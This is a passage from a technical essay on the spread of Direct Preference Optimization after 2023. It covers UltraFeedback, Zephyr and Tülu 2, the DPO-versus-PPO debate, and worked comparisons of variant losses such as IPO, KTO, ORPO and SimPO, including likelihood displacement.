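Preference data was scarcer. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called data the "first and primary issue" for preference training outside the large companies. They built a dataset labelled entirely by GPT-4, using 63,967 prompts from six public collections. Each prompt had four answers, drawn from a pool of 17 models that ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had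 to give a reason for each score. It saw all four answers to a prompt at once, which made its scoring more consistent. The 255,864 scored answers yield about 340,000 preference pairs.

Researchers already had plenty of public preference pairs before UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues count 118,263 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, nearly twice as many as Zephyr would need. But answers in that dataset average 95 tokens, compared with 305 in UltraFeedback, so UltraFeedback probably helped more through quality and variety than through volume. In support of this, a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices on four other datasets 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model with results on all four.

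The DPO paper's default learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 10⁻⁶. Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, and people in the field came to treat this very low number as a discovery, though it was only half the original default. It was more surprising to people who came from SFT, because Zephyr's SFT stage used 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times its DPO rate. A group that switched to the DPO loss but kept its SFT settings would have taken steps far too large. Tunstall and colleagues found that even at the low rate, the model ranked every training pair correctly after one pass over the data.

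A lack of suitable preference data seems the best explanation for the delay in DPO's adoption. Zephyr appeared in the same month as the UltraFeedback dataset, and the training settings that worked were close to those already in the DPO paper. The base model is a weaker explanation, since Tülu 2 also gained from DPO and used Llama 2, which had been available since July. Neither the Zephyr team nor the Tülu 2 team reported running Zephyr's recipe on the older Anthropic data, which would test the data explanation, so the only evidence for it is the timing.

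### Zephyr, October 2023

Zephyr is a chat model with 7 billion parameters that a team at Hugging Face built on Mistral 7B. For supervised fine-tuning, the team used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. Their first model, trained on all of it, made capitalization errors and began answers to simple questions with a disclaimer about having no personal experiences. The team corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered out the disclaimers, and kept about 200,000 conversations.

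"Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment" built one DPO pair from each UltraFeedback prompt. The chosen answer was the one with the highest average score, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three. Picking at random gave more varied pairs than always taking the worst answer and made the ranking harder to learn. The final model was trained with one pass of SFT and three of DPO. The project used no human labelling.

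This recipe departed from the DPO paper's advice to run SFT on the chosen answers first when reusing public data. Zephyr's pairs came from 17 other models and its SFT data from a different source, yet the recipe still worked. When the team replaced DPO with an extra round of SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers, the model got worse, so it had learned something from the comparisons that it did not learn from the best answers alone.

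All the Zephyr experiments ran on 16 A100s with 80 GB each, and a run typically took two to four hours, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. The cards alone would cost about $300,000 at the price that Khandelwal and colleagues list, far more than a normal lab could afford. But four A100s have enough memory for the same training, and would finish it in 8 to 16 hours if the speed per GPU held. A lab at the better-equipped end of Khandelwal's survey could therefore have repeated Zephyr's training overnight.

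Tunstall and colleagues measured the result mainly on two chat benchmarks from 2023. MT-Bench has questions in eight subject areas, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and the score is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from OpenAI's Davinci003. The table also includes the Tülu 2 results, which the next part covers.

| Model | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
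|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after Zephyr's SFT | None | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Xwin-LM 7B | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | RLHF by Meta | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| Tülu 2 70B | None | 7.49 | 86.6% |
| Tülu 2 70B with DPO | DPO | 7.89 | 95.1% |
| Xwin-LM 70B | PPO | 7.53 | 95.8% |

In October 2023, Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model on MT-Bench after a few hours of training and without human labels. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 on the same benchmark and GPT-4 scored 8.99, and Zephyr was much weaker than such models at mathematics and code.

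Zephyr's win over Xwin-LM 7B, one of the few open models trained with PPO, doesn't show that DPO is better than PPO. The table shows that the Mistral model was already ahead of Xwin-LM on MT-Bench before any preference training. Xwin-LM also started from Llama 2, a weaker base, and used different data.

In the team's controlled comparison, adding one pass of DPO after SFT raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00. AlpacaEval rose from 85.7% to 86.1%, a change well inside the margin of error. The larger gains in the table took three passes. DPO without SFT failed badly, scoring 4.76 on MT-Bench, and the model's output was repeatedly interrupted by stray formatting markers.

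Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the finished model. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it favours models trained on its own output, as well as long answers. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that Zephyr's AlpacaEval answers were nearly twice as long as those of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with DPO. Zephyr's good result on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is also flawed, because UltraFeedback's prompts include questions from that test. Ivison's group noticed the overlap and left TruthfulQA out of its comparisons.

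### Tülu 2, November 2023

Zephyr left open whether DPO would work on much larger models. Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI (a non-profit laboratory in Seattle) and the University of Washington, tested this within a month. They fine-tuned Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 326,154 examples, then applied DPO with UltraFeedback and Zephyr's settings. To their surprise, the same settings worked, and training was stable at every size. They called the largest model the first stable demonstration of DPO at 70 billion parameters.

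DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 8 to 11 points at each size. MT-Bench scores rose by 0.3 for the middle model and 0.4 for the largest, and did not change for the smallest. Knowledge, reasoning and coding scores mostly shifted by a few points in either direction. The exception was TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, on which the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the nearly all-English training data caused this drop. It lowered the model's average over seven benchmarks from 73.8 to 72.1, so on the group's own broad measure, the best-known DPO model of the year was slightly worse than the SFT model it came from. It was better at open-ended chat, as judged by GPT-4, and its answers were 40% longer.

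A typical university lab could not have trained this model. Training took about seven days on a 512-core slice of Google's TPUv3 hardware, supplied by Google's research programme. At two cores per chip, that is 256 chips and about 43,000 chip-hours. Four such chips would need well over a year. Using the previous section's calculations, the weights and optimizer data for a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 1,260 GB with DPO, which just fits on 16 A100s, not counting activations.

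Ivison and colleagues also tried to save compute at the SFT stage with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form. A smaller lab might have done the same. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.1% on AlpacaEval with QLoRA and 73.9% with full training, and the largest model scored 78.6% and 86.6% respectively. The team therefore didn't use QLoRA for DPO. Tunstall and colleagues had expected LoRA to do about as well as full training but had not tried it. The QLoRA result doesn't refute them, because it concerns SFT and a compressed model, but it is a reason not to assume that a gaming card would have reproduced either model.

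### Did RLHF need reinforcement learning?

The two models set off an argument among researchers, mostly on Twitter. Lambert, who had worked on both, kept a dated record of it in *Do we need RL for RLHF?* (2023), a post in his newsletter, Interconnects.

Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF, restarted the debate about DPO on 21 November. He thought DPO was a poor choice for a first round of training on real data because it has no exploration and no reward. With exploration, the policy tries out its own answers and learns how good they are, whereas DPO can learn only from the answers already in its dataset.

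Researchers at Google DeepMind had questioned, on theoretical grounds, DPO's assumption that scores can stand in for pairwise preferences, and had proposed a modified loss called IPO. On 24 November Eric Mitchell, one of the DPO paper's lead authors, replied with a page of small changes to DPO meant to address the objection. Three days later his co-author Rafael Rafailov posted a long thread on the intuitions behind DPO, with a list of experiments that the field should run before declaring a winner. The longest exchange began on 29 November, when Sasha Rush, a co-author of the Zephyr paper, asked whether PPO was inherently necessary for modern RLHF.

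On 1 December, Archit Sharma, the third lead author, posted new win rates on Anthropic's data for DPO and two modified versions, IPO and cDPO. The three methods performed about equally. The next day Mitchell reported that answers got shorter under these methods, though most people had expected them to get longer. The results were useful, but they compared DPO only with related methods, and the argument was about PPO.

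Two other projects had compared DPO with reinforcement learning, and the results of both slightly favored reinforcement learning. In Nvidia's experiments with its HelpSteer dataset, PPO scored a little higher than DPO on MT-Bench and a few other benchmarks. But the DPO runs used a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, 18 times Zephyr's, so DPO may have been badly tuned. The Starling team, which built another 7-billion-parameter chat model, found that DPO didn't significantly improve their starting model, and chose an online method instead. They suggested that the starting model had already been through a different kind of offline preference training, which may have produced the gains DPO could offer.

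In the table above, the closest to a fair comparison at large scale is between Xwin-LM 70B, trained with PPO, and Tülu 2 70B, trained with DPO. Both started from Llama 2. Xwin-LM was less than a point ahead on AlpacaEval, and Tülu 2 was about a third of a point ahead on MT-Bench. Their training data differed, so even this comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms. Ivison and colleagues listed a comparison with PPO at scale as future work.

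Lambert concluded on Interconnects that nobody knew yet, and that finding out would take at least another six months. He wondered whether direct methods had a special advantage with labels from GPT-4, which are more consistent than human ones, and whether UltraFeedback happened to suit DPO. He also asked whether keeping the reward model separate from the policy, as the leading companies did, mattered for stable training.

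The people in this debate were a small group with a stake in the outcome. Three of them had invented DPO. The Zephyr team thanked all three for advice, and the Tülu 2 team thanked two of them. So in December 2023, much of the knowledge about how to make DPO work came from a few people who talked to one another. That doesn't make their evidence wrong, and Lambert was more doubtful than his position required.

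### How large was the surge?

No reliable count of DPO papers over time appears to exist. Citations of the DPO paper would include work that only mentioned it as related research, as well as work that trained with it. A search for the name would miss papers that study only a variant, and would include papers that use DPO as a routine step in building a model for some other purpose. The number of named variants is also a poor measure, since one productive group can name several. A sound count would need people to read a sample of preference-learning papers from each year and record which method each one studied.

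The claim that DPO became a main subject of the field in 2024 rests on participants' accounts and on evidence from software and data. By December 2023, Lambert thought that open groups were adopting RLHF as fast as they had adopted instruction tuning earlier that year. In a later lecture, he says that Zephyr, Tülu 2 and similar models "opened the floodgates", and he compares the excitement about DPO methods in 2024 with that about reinforcement learning in 2025. He is well placed to judge, but he also co-authored Zephyr and Tülu 2.

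Within about six weeks of Zephyr's release, the company Argilla repeated Zephyr's DPO stage on a corrected version of UltraFeedback and released the result as Notus. The Allen Institute published another version of UltraFeedback that left out the TruthfulQA questions. TRL and the original DPO code both added IPO, so researchers could compare the two losses without implementing either.

Tunstall and colleagues put their code, data, settings and tutorials in a public repository called the Alignment Handbook, so a newcomer could start from a working recipe and change one thing. *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face*, a tutorial from January 2024, shows how to run DPO on a version of Mistral 7B with a single GPU. PyTorch later published official commands for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They run DPO with LoRA on one GPU and full DPO on four, which is the hardware of the typical academic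 in Khandelwal's survey.

DPO also spread to other toolkits. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, added it to GPT-NeoX, its software for training very large models. The group tested the new code by retraining Zephyr, which had by then become a standard way to test such software, and reported the results in *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT-NeoX*. The GPT-NeoX version ran 30 to 40% faster than TRL on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

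This evidence shows that by 2024 a student could find free data, a tested recipe and code for one GPU, and that several organisations thought DPO worth maintaining. It doesn't show how fast DPO spread.

### Universities with a few GPUs?

The best-known DPO papers only partly fit the common picture of university groups working on small machines. Besides the works already described, the table includes three variants from 2024, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, which change the form of the data or remove the reference model.

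| Work | Date | Authors' institutions | Training hardware, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | May 2023 | Stanford; CZ Biohub, a non-profit institute | Partly supplied by a Stanford research centre |
| Zephyr | October 2023 | Hugging Face | 16 A100s |
| IPO | October 2023 | Google DeepMind | Theory paper |
| Tülu 2 | November 2023 | Allen Institute for AI; University of Washington | 512-core TPUv3 for the 70-billion-parameter model |
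| KTO | February 2024 | Stanford; Contextual AI, a company | – |
| ORPO | March 2024 | KAIST, a Korean university | 4 A100s for models with 7 billion parameters |
| SimPO | May 2024 | University of Virginia; Princeton | 8 H100s |

Companies wrote two of the seven papers and co-wrote a third. University researchers took part in five, but one of those, Tülu 2, relied on a donated machine of a size that hardly any university has. Only ORPO and SimPO both have university authors and report using between one and eight GPUs. SimPO used eight H100s, which few of Khandelwal's respondents had access to.

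Tsinghua University led the work on the UltraFeedback dataset, with authors from two other universities and from Tencent, Ping An Technology and the start-up ModelBest. The project relied on GPT-4 to label a quarter of a million answers. The dataset, library and two showcase models that made DPO usable in late 2023 came largely from companies, a non-profit laboratory and one unusually large academic partnership.

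Seven famous papers are a poor sample of the whole literature because they are the ones that succeeded, and well-equipped groups may be more likely to succeed. A paper may also have used more hardware than it needed, as the estimate for Zephyr on four A100s shows. It would be more accurate to say that well-resourced groups worked out the recipe, which then ran on machines that universities already had. The missing count is needed to determine how many small groups used it.

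### Data, code and luck

Lambert gave a rival explanation for DPO's success while it was happening. He wrote on Interconnects that it "seems to have been up to chance" that the open models which broke through had used DPO, helped by UltraFeedback and DPO's ease of implementation. He attributed the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and the search for good settings, and he thought that data, tools and evaluation limited open RLHF more than the choice of algorithm did. His remark is more persuasive because he co-authored both models and so had reason to credit the method.

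Several facts support him. Cui and colleagues used UltraFeedback without DPO. They trained a reward model on it, then improved their own chat model with PPO, and also by generating many answers and keeping the best. That same autumn, open groups built strong models with online methods, including Xwin-LM and Starling. The Tülu 2 team had 256 chips and was not short of compute, but said it chose DPO because it was simple to implement.

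But DPO's simplicity and low compute requirements are hard to separate, since both come from not generating text during training. A large group may care only about the simpler engineering, while a student with four GPUs also benefits from the lower compute.

The search for settings also depends on compute. Tunstall and colleagues varied the number of passes for both SFT and DPO before settling on one for SFT and three for DPO, which was feasible because each run took 32 to 64 GPU-hours. With PPO, each trial would have needed much more compute. If the breakthrough came from trying many settings, a method whose trials needed less compute was more likely to reach it first.

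Chance may well explain why the first famous open recipe used DPO rather than PPO, but it explains less of DPO's later spread. If Xwin-LM had received the attention that Zephyr did, with its data and code published just as completely, a lab with four GPUs would still have had to run PPO, with all its difficulties, to build on it. The same lab could run Zephyr's recipe in one night.

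## What did the DPO variants change?

Most DPO variants keep the training program and replace the loss, the formula for the quantity that training minimizes. Some researchers thought DPO fitted its data too closely or learned too much from bad labels. Others wanted to train without pairs, without a reference model, or without a bias towards long answers.

The formulas are easier to compare if one quantity has its own name. For a prompt x with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the margin is

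h = log(π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x))

The margin h is zero at the start of training and grows as the policy shifts towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The DPO loss is −log σ(βh). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a family of losses as different functions of this margin.

A hypothetical pair of answers shows how the losses differ. The chosen answer has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −52 under the reference model. The rejected answer has 80 tokens and a log-probability of −88. After some training, the policy gives them −50 and −90. The chosen answer gained 2 and the rejected one lost 2, so h = 4. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513, down from 0.693 at the start.

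### Near-certain preferences and wrong labels

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, from 0.513 at h = 4 to 0.018 at h = 40, and never reaches a minimum. This can do harm if the penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't hold the policy back, and Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that it often doesn't.

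"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" starts from a general objective, which is to maximise the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) minus the drift penalty, where Ψ is any function that never decreases. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of winning. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ by as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. If one answer always wins, its reward lead must be infinite, and the best policy gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the penalty.

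Real datasets are full of pairs that look certain, because a pair with a single label records a 100% preference even if many people would have chosen the other answer. Adding labels helps only slowly. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will still all pick it about half the time. RLHF has the same objective as DPO, but Azar and colleagues think its reward model gives some protection, because in practice a reward model never reaches the infinite scores that such data imply. DPO removes the reward model and therefore loses this protection. They acknowledge that stopping training early is still possible.

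Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1. The loss becomes

(h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1 the target margin is 5, so the example pair has a loss of (4 − 5)² = 1. If the margin grew to 6, the loss would again be 1, and training would push the margin back down toward 5, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

IPO has the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens training on pairs where the answers differ little and weakens it where they differ a lot. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the target of βh = 0.5 corresponds to a 62% probability that the chosen answer is preferred, which may be too strong for a near-tie and is far too weak for an obvious choice.

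*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which appeared soon after IPO, argues that IPO also fails to enforce the drift penalty properly, because the answers in a dataset do not cover everything the reference model could write. Azar and colleagues do assume such coverage in their proof that IPO has a single correct solution. They also experimented only on small artificial problems, so they showed that DPO can overfit in this way but not how much it matters for a chat model. Researchers are still working on the problem. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour answers on which the policies agree.

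Conservative DPO (cDPO), one of the changes that Eric Mitchell proposed in November 2023, starts from the possibility that some labels are wrong. It assumes that a fraction ε of the pairs have the chosen and rejected answers swapped:

−(1 − ε) · log σ(βh) − ε · log σ(−βh)

This loss does have a minimum, where σ(βh) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the margin stops growing at about 22, and the example pair has a loss of 0.553. cDPO would have the same target as IPO, 5, if ε were 0.38. IPO addresses preferences that look certain and cDPO addresses wrong labels, but they arrive at similar fixes, with different limits on the margin.

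*ROPO* (2024) cites label noise of 20 to 40% in preference data, and a finding that 10% more noise can reduce DPO's win rate by 30%. cDPO depends on a noise rate, ε, but nobody knows its value for a given dataset, and it is unlikely to be the same for easy and hard pairs. Among newer methods, *RE-PO* drops the assumption that all labels are equally reliable, and *DPO-PRO* penalizes overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

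### Learning without pairs

People who use a chatbot may click thumbs up or thumbs down, but they seldom compare two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data, on the grounds that single good-or-bad labels are more abundant than preference pairs and cheaper to collect. For one answer y with log ratio r = log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the loss is

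λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the answer is good

λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if the answer is bad

The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for an imbalance between good and bad examples. The baseline z₀ is the policy's average drift from the reference model. If the policy raises the ratio for a good answer in a way that also increases its overall drift, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves. Computing z₀ exactly would require generating text during training, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, which takes one more pass over existing text.

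KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is named after the two psychologists behind prospect theory. The theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, become less sensitive as either gets larger, and feel losses more than gains. KTO's loss function keeps the reference point and the diminishing sensitivity. By default, though, it weights good and bad answers equally, so it has no loss aversion. In experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving somewhat more weight to good answers usually works better.

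The flattening curve also changes how training treats wrong labels. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, which are also the pairs most likely to have swapped labels. At a scaled margin βh of −3, DPO's weight is 0.95 out of a possible 1. For a good answer with β(r − z₀) = −3, KTO's weight is 0.045 out of a possible 0.25, so KTO training largely ignores the example. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right and the example is merely hard, the model fails to learn from it, a risk the paper acknowledges.

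To test whether KTO works without pairs, the group discarded 90% of the good answers from the training data for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. In another test, they trained Mistral 7B on only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO won 63% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers and DPO won 60%, each with a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The labels in both tests came from preference datasets, in which an answer counted as good because someone had preferred it to another. Thumbs-up clicks from real users may be less consistent.

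KTO also made the SFT stage optional for the larger 13- and 30-billion-parameter LLaMA models. Models trained with DPO straight after pretraining tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

### Dropping the reference model

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, tried to remove the SFT stage as well as the reference model. They started with a weakness of SFT. When they fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's data, the rejected answers became more probable too. The two kinds of answer share a topic and a conversational form, and SFT has no term that lowers the probability of bad answers. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) adds one:

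−log p(y_c) − λ · log σ( log( odds(y_c) / odds(y_r) ) )

Here p is the answer's average probability per token (the exponential of its mean token log-probability), and odds = p/(1 − p). The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second is a penalty that shrinks as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's. Neither term uses a reference model, and training can start from a pretrained model.

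Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, which makes the penalty mild. The example pair then has a loss of 1.25 + 0.079 = 1.329, and 94% of that comes from the SFT term. They trained Mistral on UltraFeedback alone, without Zephyr's separate SFT stage.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model for a different reason. A finished chat model writes its answers without one, so a loss measured relative to the reference model may improve a number that has little to do with what the model writes. As evidence, the paper reports that DPO models gave the rejected answer a higher probability per token in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly.

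The example pair has the same problem. The policy gives the chosen answer −50/40 = −1.25 per token and the rejected answer −90/80 = −1.125. DPO's reward puts the chosen answer ahead because it has improved relative to the reference model, yet token for token the policy still finds the rejected answer more natural. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) trains on the per-token figures directly:

−log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log π_θ(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π_θ(y_r|x) − γ )

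where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a lead that the chosen answer should reach. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, typical values for SimPO, the example gives −log σ(−2.5 + 2.25 − 0.5) = 1.137.

| Loss | What it compares in the example pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | A margin of 4, where larger is always better | 0.513 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | A margin of 4, with a target of 5 | 1 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 0.5 | −1.25 per token for the chosen answer, −1.125 for the rejected | 1.137 |

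The three results are on different scales, but we can still compare how much learning is left in each. The DPO margin is already on the right side of zero, and the IPO margin is nearly at its target. SimPO puts the pair on the wrong side, so training on it will produce a large update.

The use of the per-token figure is debatable. The chosen answer as a whole is still far more probable than the rejected one (a log-probability of −50 against −90) because it is half as long. Meng and colleagues say only that the per-token average approximately guides generation, but their tests are more persuasive. Without the division by length, SimPO models wrote long, repetitive text and scored worse than DPO models. The correlation between an answer's length and its per-token log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, so DPO's reference model already corrects for length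 to some extent.

Dropping the reference model saves less compute than one might expect. On eight H100s, SimPO took about 20% less time than DPO and used about 10% less memory, close to the 11% that the earlier calculation gives for removing a frozen 7-billion-parameter reference model. Meng and colleagues note that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if the program runs the reference model's passes separately. SimPO also gives up the explicit penalty for drift, so Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy close to its starting point. They concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing gets worse.

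ORPO has more in common with SimPO than its formula suggests. *RainbowPO* (2024), which breaks the variants down into components, lists ORPO's per-token averaging and its lack of a reference model, and SimPO shares both. ORPO differs in needing no separate SFT stage. However, when Meng and colleagues ran ORPO for comparison, it did better starting from an SFT model than from a pretrained one, which weakens the case for skipping that stage.

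### Strong and weak preferences

A labeller may slightly prefer one of two polite answers, or strongly prefer a polite answer to a toxic one. DPO treats both preferences the same way. Zephyr's training, for instance, ignored how far apart UltraFeedback's scores were for the two answers in each pair.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the size of the difference back in:

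−log σ(βh − Δ), where Δ = α · f(score of y_c − score of y_r)

The function f increases with the score difference, and α sets how much that difference counts. With α = 0, the method is plain DPO. If the example pair has an offset of 1, its loss rises from 0.513 to 1.037 and its weight in the update rises from 0.40 to 0.65, so it affects training more than a near-tie would. Offset DPO also needs scores, which some datasets lack. In the group's test on film reviews, with GPT-2 Large and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, offset DPO produced at least two-thirds of the best trade-offs between reward and drift.

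SimPO also uses an offset, γ, but it is the same for every pair. Meng and colleagues found that as γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate as a chat model first rose and then fell.

An offset raises the margin that training aims for without setting an upper limit, whereas IPO and conservative DPO limit the margin. These changes assume different problems with DPO, and either assumption could be right for some data. Wide margins mean that the model has learned errors if many labels are wrong, but a wider margin for a clear preference makes sense if the labels are reliable and scores are available. This is a reason to doubt that any single loss is best in general, as Ethayarajh and colleagues also conclude.

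### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while both answers lose probability. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer in the example from −52 to −55 and that of the rejected one from −88 to −100. The margin is −3 + 12 = 9, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.341. This is lower than the earlier result of 0.513, when the chosen answer gained probability, yet the policy is now 20 times less likely to write the chosen answer than before training. Lambert shows the chosen answers' log-probability falling in this way in a DPO run with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model.

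Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair. They call the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time and single-token answers. The model had to reply whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. After DPO training to prefer "No" over "Never", OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the tokens that gained were mainly other spellings of "yes". Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or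 the SFT stage. This small experiment shows that the first two are not necessary for displacement, and runs without SFT gave similar results.

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to how a model represents words. Each token has a vector, and tokens with related meanings often have similar vectors. An update that favours "No" over "Never" moves the model's internal state along the difference between their vectors. Whatever the two share, including the sense of refusal, largely cancels, and the remaining direction may point towards tokens with an unrelated or opposite meaning. For longer answers, displacement is strongest when the model's internal states for the two answers are similar. The researchers measure this similarity with a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) and use it to identify the pairs in a dataset that contribute most to displacement.

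Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The next table gives the loss for the example pair in three situations, to show under which formulas displacement lowers the loss. The offset is 1, ε is 0.1, and the KTO figure is the sum of the two answers' losses with z₀ = 0.

| Loss | Start (−52, −88) | Chosen rises (−50, −90) | Both fall (−55, −100) |
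|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.341 |
| IPO | 25 | 1 | 16 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.693 | 0.553 | 0.431 |
| KTO | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.806 |
| ORPO | 1.385 | 1.329 | 1.453 |
| SimPO | 1.241 | 1.137 | 1.137 |
| Offset DPO | 1.313 | 1.037 | 0.744 |

Only ORPO's loss is higher after both answers fall than at the start, because its SFT term depends on the chosen answer alone. IPO's loss of 16 is worse than its 1 only because a margin of 9 overshoots the target of 5. If the rejected answer had fallen to −96 instead, the IPO loss would be zero, with the chosen answer just as improbable. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO. SimPO gives the same loss whether the chosen answer rises or falls, and Meng and colleagues report that increasing γ lowers the average log-probability of chosen answers.

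Razin and colleagues list DPOP, CPO and RPO among the variants that respond to displacement by adding an SFT term to a DPO-like loss. Their analysis supports this approach, since the extra term pushes the chosen answer's probability up. In their refusal experiment, however, removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the damage more effectively than adding the term.

### Why the loss was the easiest part to vary

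Lambert describes many variants as "often a one-line change". In his code for DPO, the first three lines compute the margin and the last one turns it into a loss:

`losses = -F.logsigmoid(beta * logits)`

For IPO, the last line becomes

`losses = (logits - 1 / (2 * beta)) ** 2`

A DPO variant can keep the data, starting model and training procedure from earlier work. Hong and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's data. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran some of their tests on Zephyr's SFT model with UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues followed Zephyr's full training procedure for half of their experiments. All three groups could download the data and the starting models, and none had to pay for new human labels to train a model.

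Evaluation also needed few people, because an LLM judge could compare the results. Meng and colleagues mainly used three public benchmarks, with 1,385 questions in total, and versions of GPT-4 as the judge. At AlpacaFarm's price of $6 per thousand judgments, one judgment per question would cost under $10 per model.

Their main comparison covered nine losses in four settings, for a total of 36 trained models. At the 45 GPU-hours estimated earlier for a DPO run, training them all would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, or eight to nine days on eight GPUs. They also tuned each loss separately, which multiplies that figure, but one machine the size of theirs could still do the work in weeks or months. A comparable study of training data would have required new answers and new labels for every dataset.

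DPO variants were attractive to study because they needed little compute and allowed clean experiments. If only the loss changes, while the data and starting model stay fixed, any difference in the results should come from the loss or its tuning. The subject also drew researchers with plenty of hardware, such as Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind. But experiments that changed only the loss compared DPO-like methods only with one another. For example, Meng and colleagues tested SimPO against eight other offline losses and left the comparison with PPO to future work.

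## Did the variants improve on DPO?

The papers that introduced KTO, ORPO and SimPO all reported results as good as DPO's or better, and most of that evidence comes from GPT-4 comparing pairs of answers. Later studies that trained many methods with a common recipe found smaller differences, and the best method varied with the model and the test.

### What the variant papers reported

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems and did not claim that it beat DPO on language models. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, mostly as judged by GPT-4. They also tested KTO on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems which is scored without a judge. Replacing DPO with KTO in Zephyr's recipe raised the score from 40.0% to 53.5%.

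Hong and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, which replaces the first version's weak opponent with GPT-4 Turbo. Zephyr's win rate is 90.6% on the old version and 11.0% on the new one. A Mistral 7B model trained with ORPO on a cleaned copy of UltraFeedback reached 12.2%, and it scored about the same as Zephyr on MT-Bench (7.32 to Zephyr's 7.34). Another ORPO model, trained on the ordinary copy, scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2, so about three-quarters of the small lead over Zephyr came with the cleaner data.

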